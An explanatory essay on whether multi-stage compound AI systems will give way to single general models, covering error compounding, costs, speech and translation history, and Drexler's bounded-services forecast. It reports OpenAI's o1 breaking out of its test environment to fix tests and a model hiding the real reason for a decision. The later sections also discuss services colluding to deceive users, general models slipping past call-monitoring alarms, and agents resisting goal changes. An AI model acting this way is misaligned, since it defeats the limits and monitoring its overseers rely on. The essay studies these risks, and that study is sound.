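# Compound AI systems and single general models: is the multi-stage design a transitional phase?

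## What counts as a compound system and what counts as a single model

A compound AI system does a task with several interacting parts: one or more trained models, plus search tools, databases, checking programs and the ordinary code that passes work between them. The alternative is a single trained model that takes the input and produces the output itself. Companies build products both ways, and engineers disagree about whether better general models will make the multi-part design unnecessary.

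For example, a customer might write to a home insurer to ask whether the policy pays for a pipe that burst while the house was empty for five weeks. The answer is in the company's files, in the policy wording and an amendment from last year.

In a compound system, a small classifier might label the message a coverage question. A search step then pulls passages from the files, a ranking model sorts them, and a language model drafts a reply from the best five. A second model compares the draft with the passages and sends it back if a sentence lacks support. In the single-model version, a program gives one general model the question and the customer's whole file, say two hundred pages, and the model writes the reply in one step.

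The two versions fail in different ways. If the ranking model drops the amendment that excludes houses left empty for over thirty days, the drafting model never receives it and produces a fluent but wrong "yes". The single model receives the amendment, on page 140, but may still miss it, and an engineer then has no intermediate result to inspect.

### Drawing the line

Each step in the insurer's compound version is a stage, with its own input and output. Stages form a pipeline when the builders fix their order in advance. The classifier and the ranker are specialist models, each trained for one narrow job. Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, means looking up passages and giving them to a language model along with the question.

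"Model" needs a stricter definition than it has in everyday use. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviews 896 academic papers and more than 80 policy and standards documents, and defines a model as trained parameters plus the architecture that uses them. The database behind a RAG product is therefore part of the system, and so are the standing instructions that a company places before each conversation. The paper also cites Recital 97 of the EU's AI Act, under which a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface.

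By that test every product is a system, including the insurer's single-model version, so a more useful test is whether anything outside the model does part of the task. Choosing which five passages the model reads counts as part of the task, but loading a file or displaying a reply does not.

A compound AI system, as usually defined, tackles AI tasks with multiple interacting components, which may be repeated model calls, retrievers or external tools. The definition comes from *The shift from models to compound AI systems* (Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues, 2024), the Berkeley essay that made the term common. Repeated calls are enough, so a program that runs a single network on the same question 32 times and returns the most frequent answer is compound.

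A mixture-of-experts network counts as a single model, even though it holds many sub-networks and an internal routing layer that activates a few of them for each piece of text. Sun and colleagues classify it this way because the experts and the routing layer produce a single result together and nobody designed them to run apart. A system is compound if its router sends each request to one of several separately trained models. Models that read images are more contested. *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (Chen, Ye and Wang, 2025) classes a language model with a separate image encoder as a compound system, whereas the joint-result test would usually make it one model. The joint-result test seems better suited to the debate over whether multi-stage design is transitional, which is about parts that a builder can swap or remove.

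Then there are agents. An agent is a language model run in a loop: it chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. The software that runs the loop is the harness, also called a scaffold. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines it as the system that processes inputs, orchestrates tool calls and returns results, and adds that a test of "an agent" is always a test of harness and model together. (Usage varies. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* keeps "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions, and "harness" for the loop. The broad sense covers both.)

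An agent could answer the insurance question without a pipeline by searching the files, reading the results, searching again for exclusions and then writing the answer. *Web search tool*, Anthropic's documentation for a feature of its Claude models, describes how Claude decides when to search, while Anthropic's servers run the search and return the results. This is still a compound system under the Berkeley definition because the search engine remains separate from the model, even though the model now decides when to use it.

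Some sources use "compound" more narrowly than Berkeley does. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (Gravara, Stanisic and Nastic, 2026) reserves the term for workflows that a person has specified, and puts agents in another category. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* makes the same distinction in other terms, between "workflows", which follow predefined code paths, and "agents", in which the model directs its own steps. When an agent replaces a pipeline, the narrow usage counts this as the end of a compound system, while the Berkeley usage counts it as one compound system replacing another. A fair amount of the disagreement about the future of the design comes from this difference in definition.

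### Three claims behind "transitional"

Someone who calls the multi-stage design transitional may be making any of three predictions:

1. **Fixed orders will go.** Builders will stop writing down in advance which stage runs when, and a general model will choose each next step.
2. **Specialist models will go.** General models will take over the transcribing, ranking and classifying that narrow models do now.
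3. **Outside parts will go.** Products will need no search engine, tools or checker, because one network does all of that work internally.

These changes do not always happen together. An insurer that calls one general model at every stage of a fixed pipeline has dropped its specialists but kept its fixed order. An agent that hands scanned forms to a dedicated text-recognition model still uses a specialist, but in no fixed order. The agent that searches the files on its own fits the first two predictions but contradicts the third, about outside parts. The third is the only prediction that implies the other two, so it needs the most evidence.

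In their survey *Beyond Pipelines*, Sang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) argue against fixed orders. They define a pipeline-based agent as one in which hand-written logic constrains what the model's output can lead to, and a "model-native" agent as one in which the model itself is the rule for choosing actions. They call today's engineering-heavy agents transitory, and their timetable has designed pipelines from 2023 to 2025, a changeover until 2027, and highly autonomous agents after that. But they do not predict that all outside parts will disappear. They keep a layer of software around the model for identity checks, communication and monitoring, though its job changes from making up for what the model lacks to supporting what the model can do.

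### How errors multiply

If a task has *n* stages that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability *p*, the task succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. With ten stages at 98% each, that is 0.98¹⁰, or 81.7%, so the system fails nearly one time in five even though every stage does well when tested separately.

Now add a checker after each stage, one that catches 80% of failures and allows one retry. A stage can succeed at the first attempt (0.98), or it can fail, trigger the checker and succeed at the second (0.02 × 0.80 × 0.98 = 0.0157). That lifts each stage to 99.57% and the ten together to about 95.8%. The same sums for other values:

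| Success per stage | 10 stages | 10 stages, with checker | 100 stages | 100 stages, with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59.9% | 88.6% | 0.6% | 29.9% |
| 98% | 81.7% | 95.8% | 13.3% | 64.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% | 97.9% | 36.6% | 81.2% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 99.8% | 90.5% | 98.0% |

People often cite figures like these against pipelines, but *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) uses the 99% row to argue for more checking. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) derives the same formula for the steps of a model's reasoning, so it also applies to a single model that has to get ten dependent steps right. But in a compound system, outside code can test the intermediate result between steps.

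The calculation leans on several assumptions, and practice strains all of them.

**Independent failures.** The overall chance of success always equals the product of each step's chance of success *given that all the earlier ones succeeded*, as *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (2025) sets out. Using one average number for every step is a shortcut, and *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) calls the result an "intuition pump" because the true figure can be higher or lower. If a few badly scanned files defeat every stage, the failures fall in the same runs, and ten stages at 98% could mean close to 98% overall. The shortcut overestimates success when a builder measures a stage on clean test inputs and then feeds it the previous stage's output. For example, a retrieved passage can contain the right clause, and so pass its own test, but cut off the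 exception that follows. More generally, *Correction and Corruption* (2026) says that measurements of neighbouring stages combine into a forecast only if the pass-or-fail mark between them keeps the information that the later stage needs.

*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025) traced most unrecoverable failures to a flawed plan in the first step. When GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, did the planning on a logic benchmark, it introduced an error in 28.6% of cases. A pipeline with that planner followed by nine stages that each succeed 98% of the time would succeed 59.5% of the time. Making the other nine stages perfect would raise that only to 71.4%.

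A retry is often not independent of the first attempt. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) had models write data-analysis code, either from one prompt or in separate steps. Gemini Flash 3 completed every single-prompt run but no stepwise runs, because it mishandled a file path at step two every time. If every caught failure recurs on the retry, the checker adds nothing and the figure drops back to 81.7%.

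Adding a different model as a backup helps less than one might hope. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models on competition mathematics problems and found that all 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems, compared with the 2.3% expected from the correlations between pairs of models. The 5.2% figure is based on only 17 problems, so the exact rate is uncertain.

**The checker catches what the worker misses.** A test suite, or a line of code that compares two dates, fails for different reasons than a language model does, but a second language model may make the same mistakes as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agree substantially even when both are wrong, and that the overlap grows with accuracy. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that failed a question chose the same wrong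 option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model had the right answer. An 80% catch rate should therefore be measured for each pairing of worker and checker.

**No false alarms.** Real checkers also reject some correct results. Suppose this one rejects 10% of them. If the retry is as good as the first attempt, this does little harm, and the ten stages together still succeed 93.9% of the time. But if the retry comes from a weaker model that is right 70% of the time, the success rate falls to 96.2% for each stage and 67.7% for the whole system, well below the rate with no checker.

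Another premise is that every stage must succeed, which mostly holds in a strict pipeline. An agent, however, can run its code, get an error message and try something else. It loses time and money but may still complete the task. Anthropic considers such feedback from the environment crucial at each step, though it warns that an agent's autonomy can also let errors compound.

### Tokens, waiting and engineering time

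Providers charge for language models by the token, a unit of text that is often a short word or a piece of a longer one. For tool use, Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* lists charges for all the tokens the model reads, including tool descriptions, all the tokens it writes, and in some cases each use of a tool. Each web search costs one cent, and its results also count as input tokens in that turn and every later turn of the conversation.

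Extra text quickly makes a system more expensive. In a question-answering system that Gravara and colleagues built, retrieving five passages raised the cost by 42% over no retrieval. Retrieving twenty raised it by 163% and gave lower accuracy than five. Checkers also add calls. The ten-stage example needs ten calls for the work, ten for the checks and, on average, fewer than one for retries.

A single model can still cost more. With the single-model version, the insurer pays for the model to read two hundred pages with every question, while the compound version reads only a handful of passages. A router can also send easy requests to a cheaper model. The same question-answering system, with a router and five passages, cost 27% less than sending everything to GPT-4o-mini but scored 2.5 points lower.

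Latency, the wait for an answer, adds up when stages run one after another. Stages that run in parallel take as long as the slowest one. A builder with a fixed time limit has to divide it among the stages. For example, Zaharia and colleagues ask whether a system that must answer in 100 milliseconds should give 20 to the search and 80 to the language model, or the reverse. More computation does not always improve the answer. When Gravara and colleagues had a small model answer each mathematics problem 16 times instead of 8 and took the majority answer, the wait doubled to 16.5 seconds and accuracy fell from 84% to 83%.

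Engineering time is harder to estimate. End-to-end training adjusts every parameter in a network automatically by calculating how a small change in each would affect the error in the final result. That calculation doesn't work through a search engine or a code interpreter. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2025) surveys 26 methods for optimizing compound systems automatically and notes that people still tune prompts and pipelines largely by trial and error.

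The settings also interact. In the question-answering system above, the best number of passages moved from 5 to 15 when the builders changed how readily the router used the cheap model, so they had to tune the two together. When a new model is released, builders may have to revisit all of these choices. Anthropic reports that teams with automated tests then upgrade in days, while teams without them face weeks of testing. Single-model products need such tests too, but they have fewer parts to check when a score drops. According to Gravara and colleagues, working out which stage of a compound system caused the drop is still an open research problem.

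## Speech, translation and driving before 2020: which pipelines were replaced

Speech engineers built pipelines for decades before anyone connected a language model to a search engine. Between 2014 and 2020, single neural networks replaced most of the stages in those pipelines. Translation systems changed the same way in about half the time, but most self-driving cars kept separate modules.

### Speech recognition, stage by stage

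A traditional recogniser has three main stages. The acoustic model estimates which phonemes, the basic sounds of a language, are in each short slice of sound. A hand-written pronunciation dictionary maps strings of phonemes to words, so "k ae t" becomes "cat". The language model estimates how likely each word sequence is, which helps the system choose between "I" and "eye". As Sainath, Prabhavalkar and colleagues (2017) explain in *No Need for a Lexicon?*, engineers developed the three stages independently and on different data.

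Neural networks first improved individual stages of the pipeline. *End-to-End Speech Recognition* (Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, describes how deep learning replaced earlier methods for acoustic and language modelling while the surrounding architecture stayed the same.

Hannun, Case and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Speech*, went further. Their network at Baidu took in a spectrogram, a record of the frequencies in a sound over time, and output a probability for each letter at each moment. It used no phonemes and no dictionary. On its own it tended to spell by ear, writing "arther n tickets for the game" for "are there any tickets for the game". So the team kept an outside language model and searched for the text *c* with the highest combined score:

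Q(*c*) = log P(*c* | audio) + α log P_LM(*c*) + β × (number of words)

P_LM is the language model's probability for the text, and the builders tune α and β by experiment. This external language model learned from 220 million phrases, far more text than the roughly three million transcribed recordings contained.

*Listen, Attend and Spell* (Chan, Jaitly and colleagues, 2015) also moved much of the language model's function into the network. The network's "listener" compresses the sound, and its "speller" writes one letter at a time, using the relevant stretch of sound and the letters already written. It was still less accurate than Google's pipeline. *State-of-the-art Speech Recognition With Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Chiu, Sainath and colleagues, 2017) improved the same design and trained it on six times as much audio, which made it more accurate than the production pipeline.

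The usual measure is word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken. The last two rows below come from *RWTH ASR Systems for LibriSpeech* (Lüscher, Beck and colleagues, 2019), which compared systems on audiobook recordings.

| Source and test | Audio used to train the network | Single network | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hannun and colleagues, phone calls | 300 hours | 25.9% | 18.4% |
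| Hannun and colleagues, phone calls | 2,300 hours | 16.0% | 18.4% |
| Chan and colleagues, voice search | 2,000 hours | 10.3% | 8.0% |
| Chiu and colleagues, voice search | 12,500 hours | 5.6% | 6.7% |
| Lüscher and colleagues, audiobooks | 100 hours | 14.7% | 5.8% |
| Lüscher and colleagues, audiobooks | 960 hours | 4.8% | 4.4% |

Some of these comparisons are uneven. The 16.0% result comes from averaging four networks, while the pipeline figure beside it is the best published at the time. In the audiobook rows, only the pipeline had an outside language model. With stronger language models on both sides, the pipeline had an error rate of 2.3% and the team's network 2.8%. A rival network trained on artificially altered recordings reached 2.5%, so the best pipeline still led on that benchmark in May 2019.

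Products also had to transcribe speech in real time, handle unusual requests and use the names in a person's contact list, according to *Streaming End-to-end Speech Recognition For Mobile Devices* (He, Sainath and colleagues, 2018). *A Streaming On-Device End-to-End Model Surpassing Server-Side Conventional Model Quality and Latency* (2020) reports that Google by then had a single network that ran on the phone and beat its server-side pipeline on both error rate and delay.

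The external language model lasted longest of the pipeline's parts. The 2017 network took up 0.4 GB, compared with 7.2 GB for the pipeline's three stages, but both systems still used an 80 GB language model for the final ranking of their candidate transcripts. This step lowered the network's error rate only from 5.8% to 5.6%.

### Google's change of translation system

Phrase-based translation, the standard method before 2016, splits a sentence into short phrases, looks up candidate translations for each, and assembles the result using separate scores for phrase choice, word order and fluency. In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) replaced these steps with one network that reads the whole source sentence and produces the translation piece by piece.

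Google's network scored 38.95 on a public English-to-French test after training on 36 million sentence pairs, while the best phrase-based system scored 37.0. The scores are in BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation. For English to German, with five million training pairs, the network scored 24.6 and the best phrase-based system scored 20.7. Google's own training collections were a hundred to a thousand times larger than these public ones.

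The paper's best-known claim is that the new system cut translation errors by 60%. This figure is based on people's ratings of translations from 0 to 6, rather than a count of errors. It measures how much of the gap in ratings between the old system and human translators the new system closed. From English to Spanish, the old system averaged 4.89, the new one 5.43 and human translators 5.50, so the new system closed 87% of the gap. From English to Chinese, it closed 58%. The raters saw isolated sentences from Wikipedia and news sites, 500 for each language pair, and longer texts might have given a different result.

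The networks that replaced these pipelines were also specialized. Google had separate networks for transcribing English speech and for translation, and neither could do the other's task. This history is therefore good evidence that one network can replace a multi-stage pipeline, but weaker evidence that a general model will replace specialized ones.

### Why joint training won

**A later stage cannot recover information that an earlier one discards.** Anything a program can work out from a string of phonemes, it could in principle also work out from the recording. Pipelines reduce the loss by passing on several candidates with their scores, but some loss remains. Chan and colleagues kept 32 candidate transcripts for each recording before the final ranking, and even choosing the best one every time would have left 4.3% of the words wrong.

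Sainath and colleagues tested whether a speech recognizer needs a pronunciation dictionary. They trained the same kind of network to output either letters or phonemes, which a dictionary and a separate language model then turned into words. With a weaker network, the error rates were nearly equal, at 9.8% for letters and 9.7% for phonemes. With a stronger one, the letter version had the lower error rate, 8.0% against 8.6%. The phoneme version turned "Easy Metallica songs" into "AZ Metallica songs" because it chose the sounds before the words. On Indian English, the error rate was 18.4% for letters and 31.6% for phonemes, partly because the dictionary did not match how people spoke. The dictionary did help with rare names, such as Ronkonkoma, a town in New York.

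**Each stage aims at its own target.** An acoustic model that gets better at labelling slices of sound does not necessarily get more words right. Chiu and colleagues added the expected number of word errors to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = E[word errors] + λ × (ordinary letter-prediction loss)

Here λ is the weight of the second term, which keeps training stable. This step alone lowered the error rate from 6.7% to 5.8%. Without it, the network would only have matched the pipeline before the final ranking. But pipelines can get some of the same benefit. Lüscher and colleagues retrained their acoustic model to reduce errors over whole utterances, which lowered the pipeline's error rate from 4.4% to 3.8%.

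**Later stages don't learn to correct earlier ones.** A pipeline's language model is trained on clean text, which doesn't include the acoustic model's typical mistakes. Joint training adjusts every layer to reduce errors in the final transcript, so the later layers adapt to what the earlier ones produce. It still takes some care. Chan and colleagues first trained their speller using only the correct previous letters, so it didn't learn to recover from its own mistakes. Feeding it its own predictions 10% of the time cut the error rate without an outside language model from 16.2% to 14.1%.

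### What "The Bitter Lesson" claims

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wrote the essay most often cited for the view that pipelines are temporary, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argues that general methods that take advantage of computation eventually win by a large margin because computation keeps getting cheaper. Two methods, search (trying out many possibilities) and learning, seem to keep improving as computation grows.

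The essay bases this on a pattern in the history of AI. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a system, which always helps in the short term, but progress then levels off. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, scaling up search and learning. Its examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

Sutton's speech example starts with a competition in the 1970s in which hidden Markov models, a statistical method, beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. He treats deep learning as the latest step in the same direction. But hidden Markov models were also central to the pipelines that Deep Speech set out to replace, so the example doesn't fit neatly into the dispute over pipelines.

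The essay argues against building human knowledge into systems by hand. A pronunciation dictionary is clearly that kind of knowledge. The choice of stages may be as well, since phonemes are a linguist's idea of how speech works, so the essay is a reasonable argument against fixed pipelines. It does not discuss how many parts a system should have or whether engineers should train them together, and it is a poor argument against search engines, checkers or other outside parts. Its praise for search even supports compound systems, since a program that calls one network thousands of times to compare possible moves in Go is a compound system under the Berkeley definition.

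The essay also gives no timetable, beyond saying that much more computation becomes available over slightly longer than a typical research project. A company that needs a working product next year could accept the essay's whole argument and still build the pipeline.

### The case from driving

End-to-end driving goes back to ALVINN, a neural network from 1989. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016) made the best-known theoretical argument against it in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*. Both worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems.

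The paper compares a single network that turns camera and radar signals directly into steering and acceleration with a system of separate modules that detect vehicles, find the lanes, choose a manoeuvre and carry it out. It acknowledges that the single network needs no labels for the steps in between, but objects to the number of examples needed to reach a very low failure rate and to show that a system has reached it.

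Let ε be the highest acceptable chance of failure per example. To tell a system that fails at rate ε from one that fails at 2ε, a tester needs an average of 1/(2ε) examples just to see the worse system fail once. If ε is one in a billion, that is 500 million examples for testing alone, and training probably takes several orders of magnitude more.

Modules offer a way around this if an accident requires several things to go wrong together. For example, the car may hit another vehicle only if the camera misses it, the radar misses it too, and it is in a dangerous position. Call such events *z*₁ to *z*_T. If the earlier events never raise the probability of the next by more than a factor *c*, then

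P(all occur) ≤ *c*ᵀ × P(*z*₁) × P(*z*₂) × … × P(*z*_T)

With three events at one in a million each and *c* = 1.1, the bound is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. Nobody could test for such a low rate directly, but by the paper's formula, roughly 23 million examples in which none of the three events occurs would establish all three one-in-a-million figures with 99% confidence. Multiplying probabilities helps the builder here, whereas it makes a ten-stage pipeline less reliable when any one failure is enough to break it.

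The chance that the whole car fails is then at most twice the sum of the modules' failure rates, plus the chance that it fails although every module worked. (This step assumes only that all the modules work together at least half the time.)

How convincing this is depends mostly on *c*. Suppose the camera and the radar each miss one vehicle in a million, but they tend to fail together in heavy spray, so that the radar misses one in ten of the vehicles that the camera misses. Both then miss the same vehicle one time in ten million, rather than the one in a trillion expected if their failures were independent, so *c* is 100,000. To measure *c*, a builder needs many cases in which the camera has already failed, and those are hard to collect. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua defend one version of the assumption, arguing that vehicles in dangerous positions are close and so should be easier to detect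 than average. That seems plausible for distance, but not for bad weather.

The leftover term is a bigger problem. The paper attributes it to events such as a sudden tyre explosion and assumes it is close to zero, but it also includes every situation nobody thought to build a module for. Measuring it takes on the order of 1/ε examples of the whole car driving, which is the same burden the argument was supposed to avoid.

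Later theory supports a more modest version of the claim, in which the advantage is real but not exponential, as it was in the 2016 result. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) reports that, for tasks that repeat one learned step *T* times, a learner given only final answers needs a number of examples proportional to *T* in the worst case. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of rules, the number need not grow with *T* if the training data also shows the intermediate steps. But end-to-end learning is sometimes easier. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs rules that are hard to learn one step at a time but all give the same answer after two steps, so an end-to-end learner has nothing to learn. A single network can also have the advantage, because it comes from labelled steps and does not require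 separate parts.

### Data, goals and rare errors

Single networks first replaced pipelines in tasks where people had already produced huge numbers of matched inputs and outputs. *Deep Speech 2* (Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues, 2015) reports that one model design had an error rate of 29.2% when trained on 120 hours of audio, 13.8% on 1,200 hours and 8.5% on 12,000 hours. A pronunciation dictionary supplies knowledge that a network would otherwise have to learn from recordings, so it helps most when recordings are scarce.

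Translation followed the same pattern. Koehn (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, found that neural systems did worse than phrase-based ones with little training data and better with a lot. Östling and Tiedemann (2017), in *Neural machine translation for low-resource languages*, found that the standard neural system they tested failed completely when trained on 70,000 tokens of text. But *Exploring Benefits of Transfer Learning in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) cites 2019 work in which more careful training let neural systems outperform phrase-based ones even with little data.

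Joint training also needs a final goal that a computer can score. Speech has one, because each word in a transcript is either right or wrong. Translation is harder to score. When Wu and colleagues trained their French system further to raise its BLEU score, the score rose from 40.35 to 41.16 but the human ratings slipped from 4.46 to 4.44, so they left that step out of their tests on Google's own data. Driving is harder still, because a network can closely match a human driver's steering on nearly every recorded mile and still do the wrong thing in the second before a crash.

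Average scores also hide rare errors, which matter more in some tasks than in others. Google's translation network once translated a sentence about events that had "unnerved" foreign investors as saying that the events had attracted them. The old phrase-based system got that sentence right. A translation service can tolerate an occasional reversal if most of its output improves, and a voice-search user can repeat the question. A carmaker can't accept rare errors in exchange for a better average, so it had a reason to keep modules that engineers could test one at a time, even if the formal argument for them had gaps.

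## The 2019 forecast of many bounded AI services

The networks that replaced the speech and translation pipelines each did one job. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, expected advanced AI to stay specialized in this way. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, forecast that a growing collection of task-focused services would come to do any task a person can do, often better. Drexler called this comprehensive AI services (CAIS). He argued against the idea that progress leads to artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a single agent that improves itself and pursues its own goals.

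Drexler (2019), in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, a set of workshop slides, put the case as a chain of short questions and answers. With the report's details filled in, it runs as follows:

1. AI systems come from research and development, which consists of tasks such as designing a network, choosing training data and testing the result.
2. AI is automating more and more human tasks, so it will automate these too.
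3. Each automated task speeds up the next round of research. The improvement happens across many tools and teams, and no system has to rewrite itself.
4. Once automated research can produce a new service for any task that someone requests, the whole collection is generally intelligent, even if no part of it is.
5. A self-improving general agent would then be harder to build and offer customers nothing extra.

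The last step is the most open to dispute. The first four suggest that a collection of services could do everything, but not that it would be the cheapest or quickest way to do so.

Drexler also sketched how such a collection might work. The system represents each task and each service as a vector, a list of numbers, so that similar tasks and services lie close together. When a request arrives, the system picks the nearest service. If no service is near enough, a slower service that uses more computation trains a new network to fill the gap.

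Drexler knew that end-to-end training was outperforming other approaches, and used Google's translation network as an example of a service. But he thought it implausible that training one system would be the best way to get both witty conversation and skilful driving. If a driving network is trained only on road data, that data may rarely include a child chasing a ball, which is common in playgrounds. He expected a separate model of human behaviour to serve the driving system and many others.

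### Why bounded services looked safer

Much of the worry about AGI agents comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that an agent with almost any long-range goal has reason to keep itself running, gather resources and resist changes to the goal. Drexler replies that this applies only to goals about the indefinite future. A translation system is finished when it returns the translated sentence, so acquiring more computers would only waste effort. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2019) illustrates this with a superintelligent Google Translate that handles complicated multilingual puns but is still a translation app.

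Drexler's other reasons concern the connections between services, where engineers can intervene without understanding how any network works internally. They decide what information each service receives, what it keeps between jobs and how much computing power it gets. A service can't pass on information it doesn't have. Engineers can also watch which services a system calls, and it should raise an alarm if a system that organises food production starts calling a service for synthesising neurotoxins.

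Separate services can also check each other, with some proposing answers and others looking for faults. They could deceive the user only if they all colluded, which Drexler thought builders could make very difficult.

He didn't think the design was safe by itself. He wrote that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and expected someone to build AGI agents unless others actively prevented it. He also warned that stable parts could behave dangerously when combined. In one of his examples, a learning system with internet access and the goal of moving as much money as possible into certain accounts might bet against a company and then crash a power grid.

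### Why tools might turn into agents

Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that AI that acts will outcompete AI that only gives advice. He is responding to Holden Karnofsky's proposal for "tool AI", which would calculate and display options, as Google Maps does, and leave the decision to a person. Gwern's two main arguments both matter for Drexler's services.

The economic one is that people are slow. If a person accounts for a share *h* of the time a job takes, and AI makes the rest *k* times faster, the whole job speeds up by

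1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*)

If *h* is one half, a tenfold improvement in the AI makes the job only 1.8 times faster, and no improvement can make it more than twice as fast. People can also make the result worse. Gwern writes that in chess games between mixed teams of people and computers, the human players once added a lot by choosing among the computer's suggestions, but from around 2007, human mistakes, even misclicks, increasingly decided who won.

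The other argument is that acting helps a system learn. An agent can choose which data to study, which experiment to run next and how long to think. A medical trial yields more information if it moves patients towards the treatments whose effects are hardest to estimate than if it splits them evenly, and gains of 50% or more are possible. Gwern adds that an agent can always choose to only answer questions, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

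Drexler had already accepted part of the economic argument. He expected competition to force people to hand fast, tactical decisions in markets and on battlefields to machines, but thought people would keep the strategic decisions, where speed matters less and there is time to evaluate advice. His services can also be agents, as long as their tasks have limits. The learning argument doesn't rule that out, because an agent can choose its data and experiments within a single job. So Gwern's essay makes a strong case against AI that only advises, but a weaker one against an agent that someone starts for one job and stops when it's done.

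Gwern was right about the commercial incentives. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, observes that AI companies are trying to build agents because their users want them and because it makes business sense.

### Tasks that do not divide

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who had discussed the report with Drexler, agreed that services would probably replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before one system could do nearly everything. But Ngo (2019) objected in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* that more powerful services are harder to make safe, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a single agent.

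Ngo uses his own comments as an example. While writing them, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which came from conversations and reading and kept changing as he wrote. It isn't clear how to divide that work between a service that understands ideas and a service that writes essays. Ngo accepts that advanced AI might have parts, but he doubts that parts with roles and connections people can understand will compete with ones that training discovers. The pronunciation dictionary in speech recognition is a good example of what he means.

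He also points out that people use the same mental abilities for most tasks. If many services need those abilities, it is more efficient to build them once, in a system that can also pick up new tasks quickly.

Even with bounded services, something has to combine them for each new task. Ngo calls this an overseer. It would need broad knowledge of the world and would have to carry out long plans. If it had goals of its own, it could use the bounded services to pursue them. Ngo guesses that Drexler would build the overseer out of bounded services too, so the question is again whether the divided version can compete.

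Ngo also doubted that people would stay in charge of strategy. If a chief executive can't improve on an AI's advice, or on another AI's execution of it, a competitor can save money by operating without one.

### The forecast against the AI of 2026

Ngo's point about shared abilities has held up better than Drexler's expectation of narrow training. One general model now translates, writes software, summarises contracts and answers medical questions. Drexler had found it "difficult to imagine" what it would mean for a single system to generalise across the whole range of human knowledge. Yet his own report included an early hint that one model could handle several tasks. Google had trained one translation network on twelve language pairs, and it came reasonably close to the best single-pair networks without using more parameters.

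The forecast did better on how people would use AI. A company typically gives a copy of a general model one job, with access to certain files and tools. The model's parameters usually stay fixed between releases, as Drexler expected when he separated learning from doing the work. But he imagined an automated developer training a network for each new service, whereas now someone can often create one by writing a page of instructions for an existing model.

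So the forecast was largely wrong about specialist models, but right so far that models would still need outside parts. Even that success is hard to judge, because Drexler defines "service" broadly enough to include agents and the coordination of all other services behind a single interface. Ngo complained in 2019 that the term replaced one fuzzy idea with another. A general agent that takes on bounded jobs could count as evidence for either side.

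Drexler believes that events have borne out his forecast. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, an essay that was online by January 2026, he writes that compound systems "have become dominant". He cites a sentence from the Berkeley essay of February 2024, which is too old to settle the matter for 2026. The Berkeley definition also counts one general model with a search tool as compound, so compound systems could be dominant without specialists being common. A June 2025 article in Drexler's newsletter, *AI Prospects*, is subtitled "even being a generalist becomes a specialized role". That view allows for general models, but in many products the general model now handles most of the tasks.

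### Do separate stages make AI easier to oversee?

A company might choose separate stages for safety, even if a single model did the job slightly better. In the home insurer's compound system, the log holds the retrieved passages, the draft and the checker's objections, so an engineer can look there for the faulty step if the reply is wrong.

*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025) used records like these to trace failures back to the planning step. But finding the faulty stage is still the open problem Gravara and colleagues describe. It is easiest when each intermediate result is clearly right or wrong on its own.

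A readable message may also omit the real reason for a decision. Suppose a model recommends refusing a claim and writes that the house was empty for too long. The customer's postcode may have tipped the decision, and the model may have come up with the more respectable reason afterwards. The next stage and any human auditor get only the stated reason. An engineer can test for this by changing the postcode and rerunning the case, but that test works just as well on a single model.

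Drexler's argument partly survives this objection, because he claimed that builders could know and limit what each part receives, not that messages would explain what happens inside a network. General models weaken that claim too, since every stage now brings broad knowledge from its training. A model that plans meals may also know a lot of chemistry, so it doesn't have to send a separate chemistry service the neurotoxin request that would raise an alarm.

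Limits on actions are more reliable. If a stage has no access to the payment system, it can't send money, whatever the model writes. But software outside the model has to enforce the limit, because a bounded task doesn't guarantee bounded behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement cites OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. Drexler expected stronger optimisation to keep a system focused on its task, but o1 left its environment to get the task done. This is a good argument for outside controls, but not for many stages, because a single agent's tools can have the same limits.

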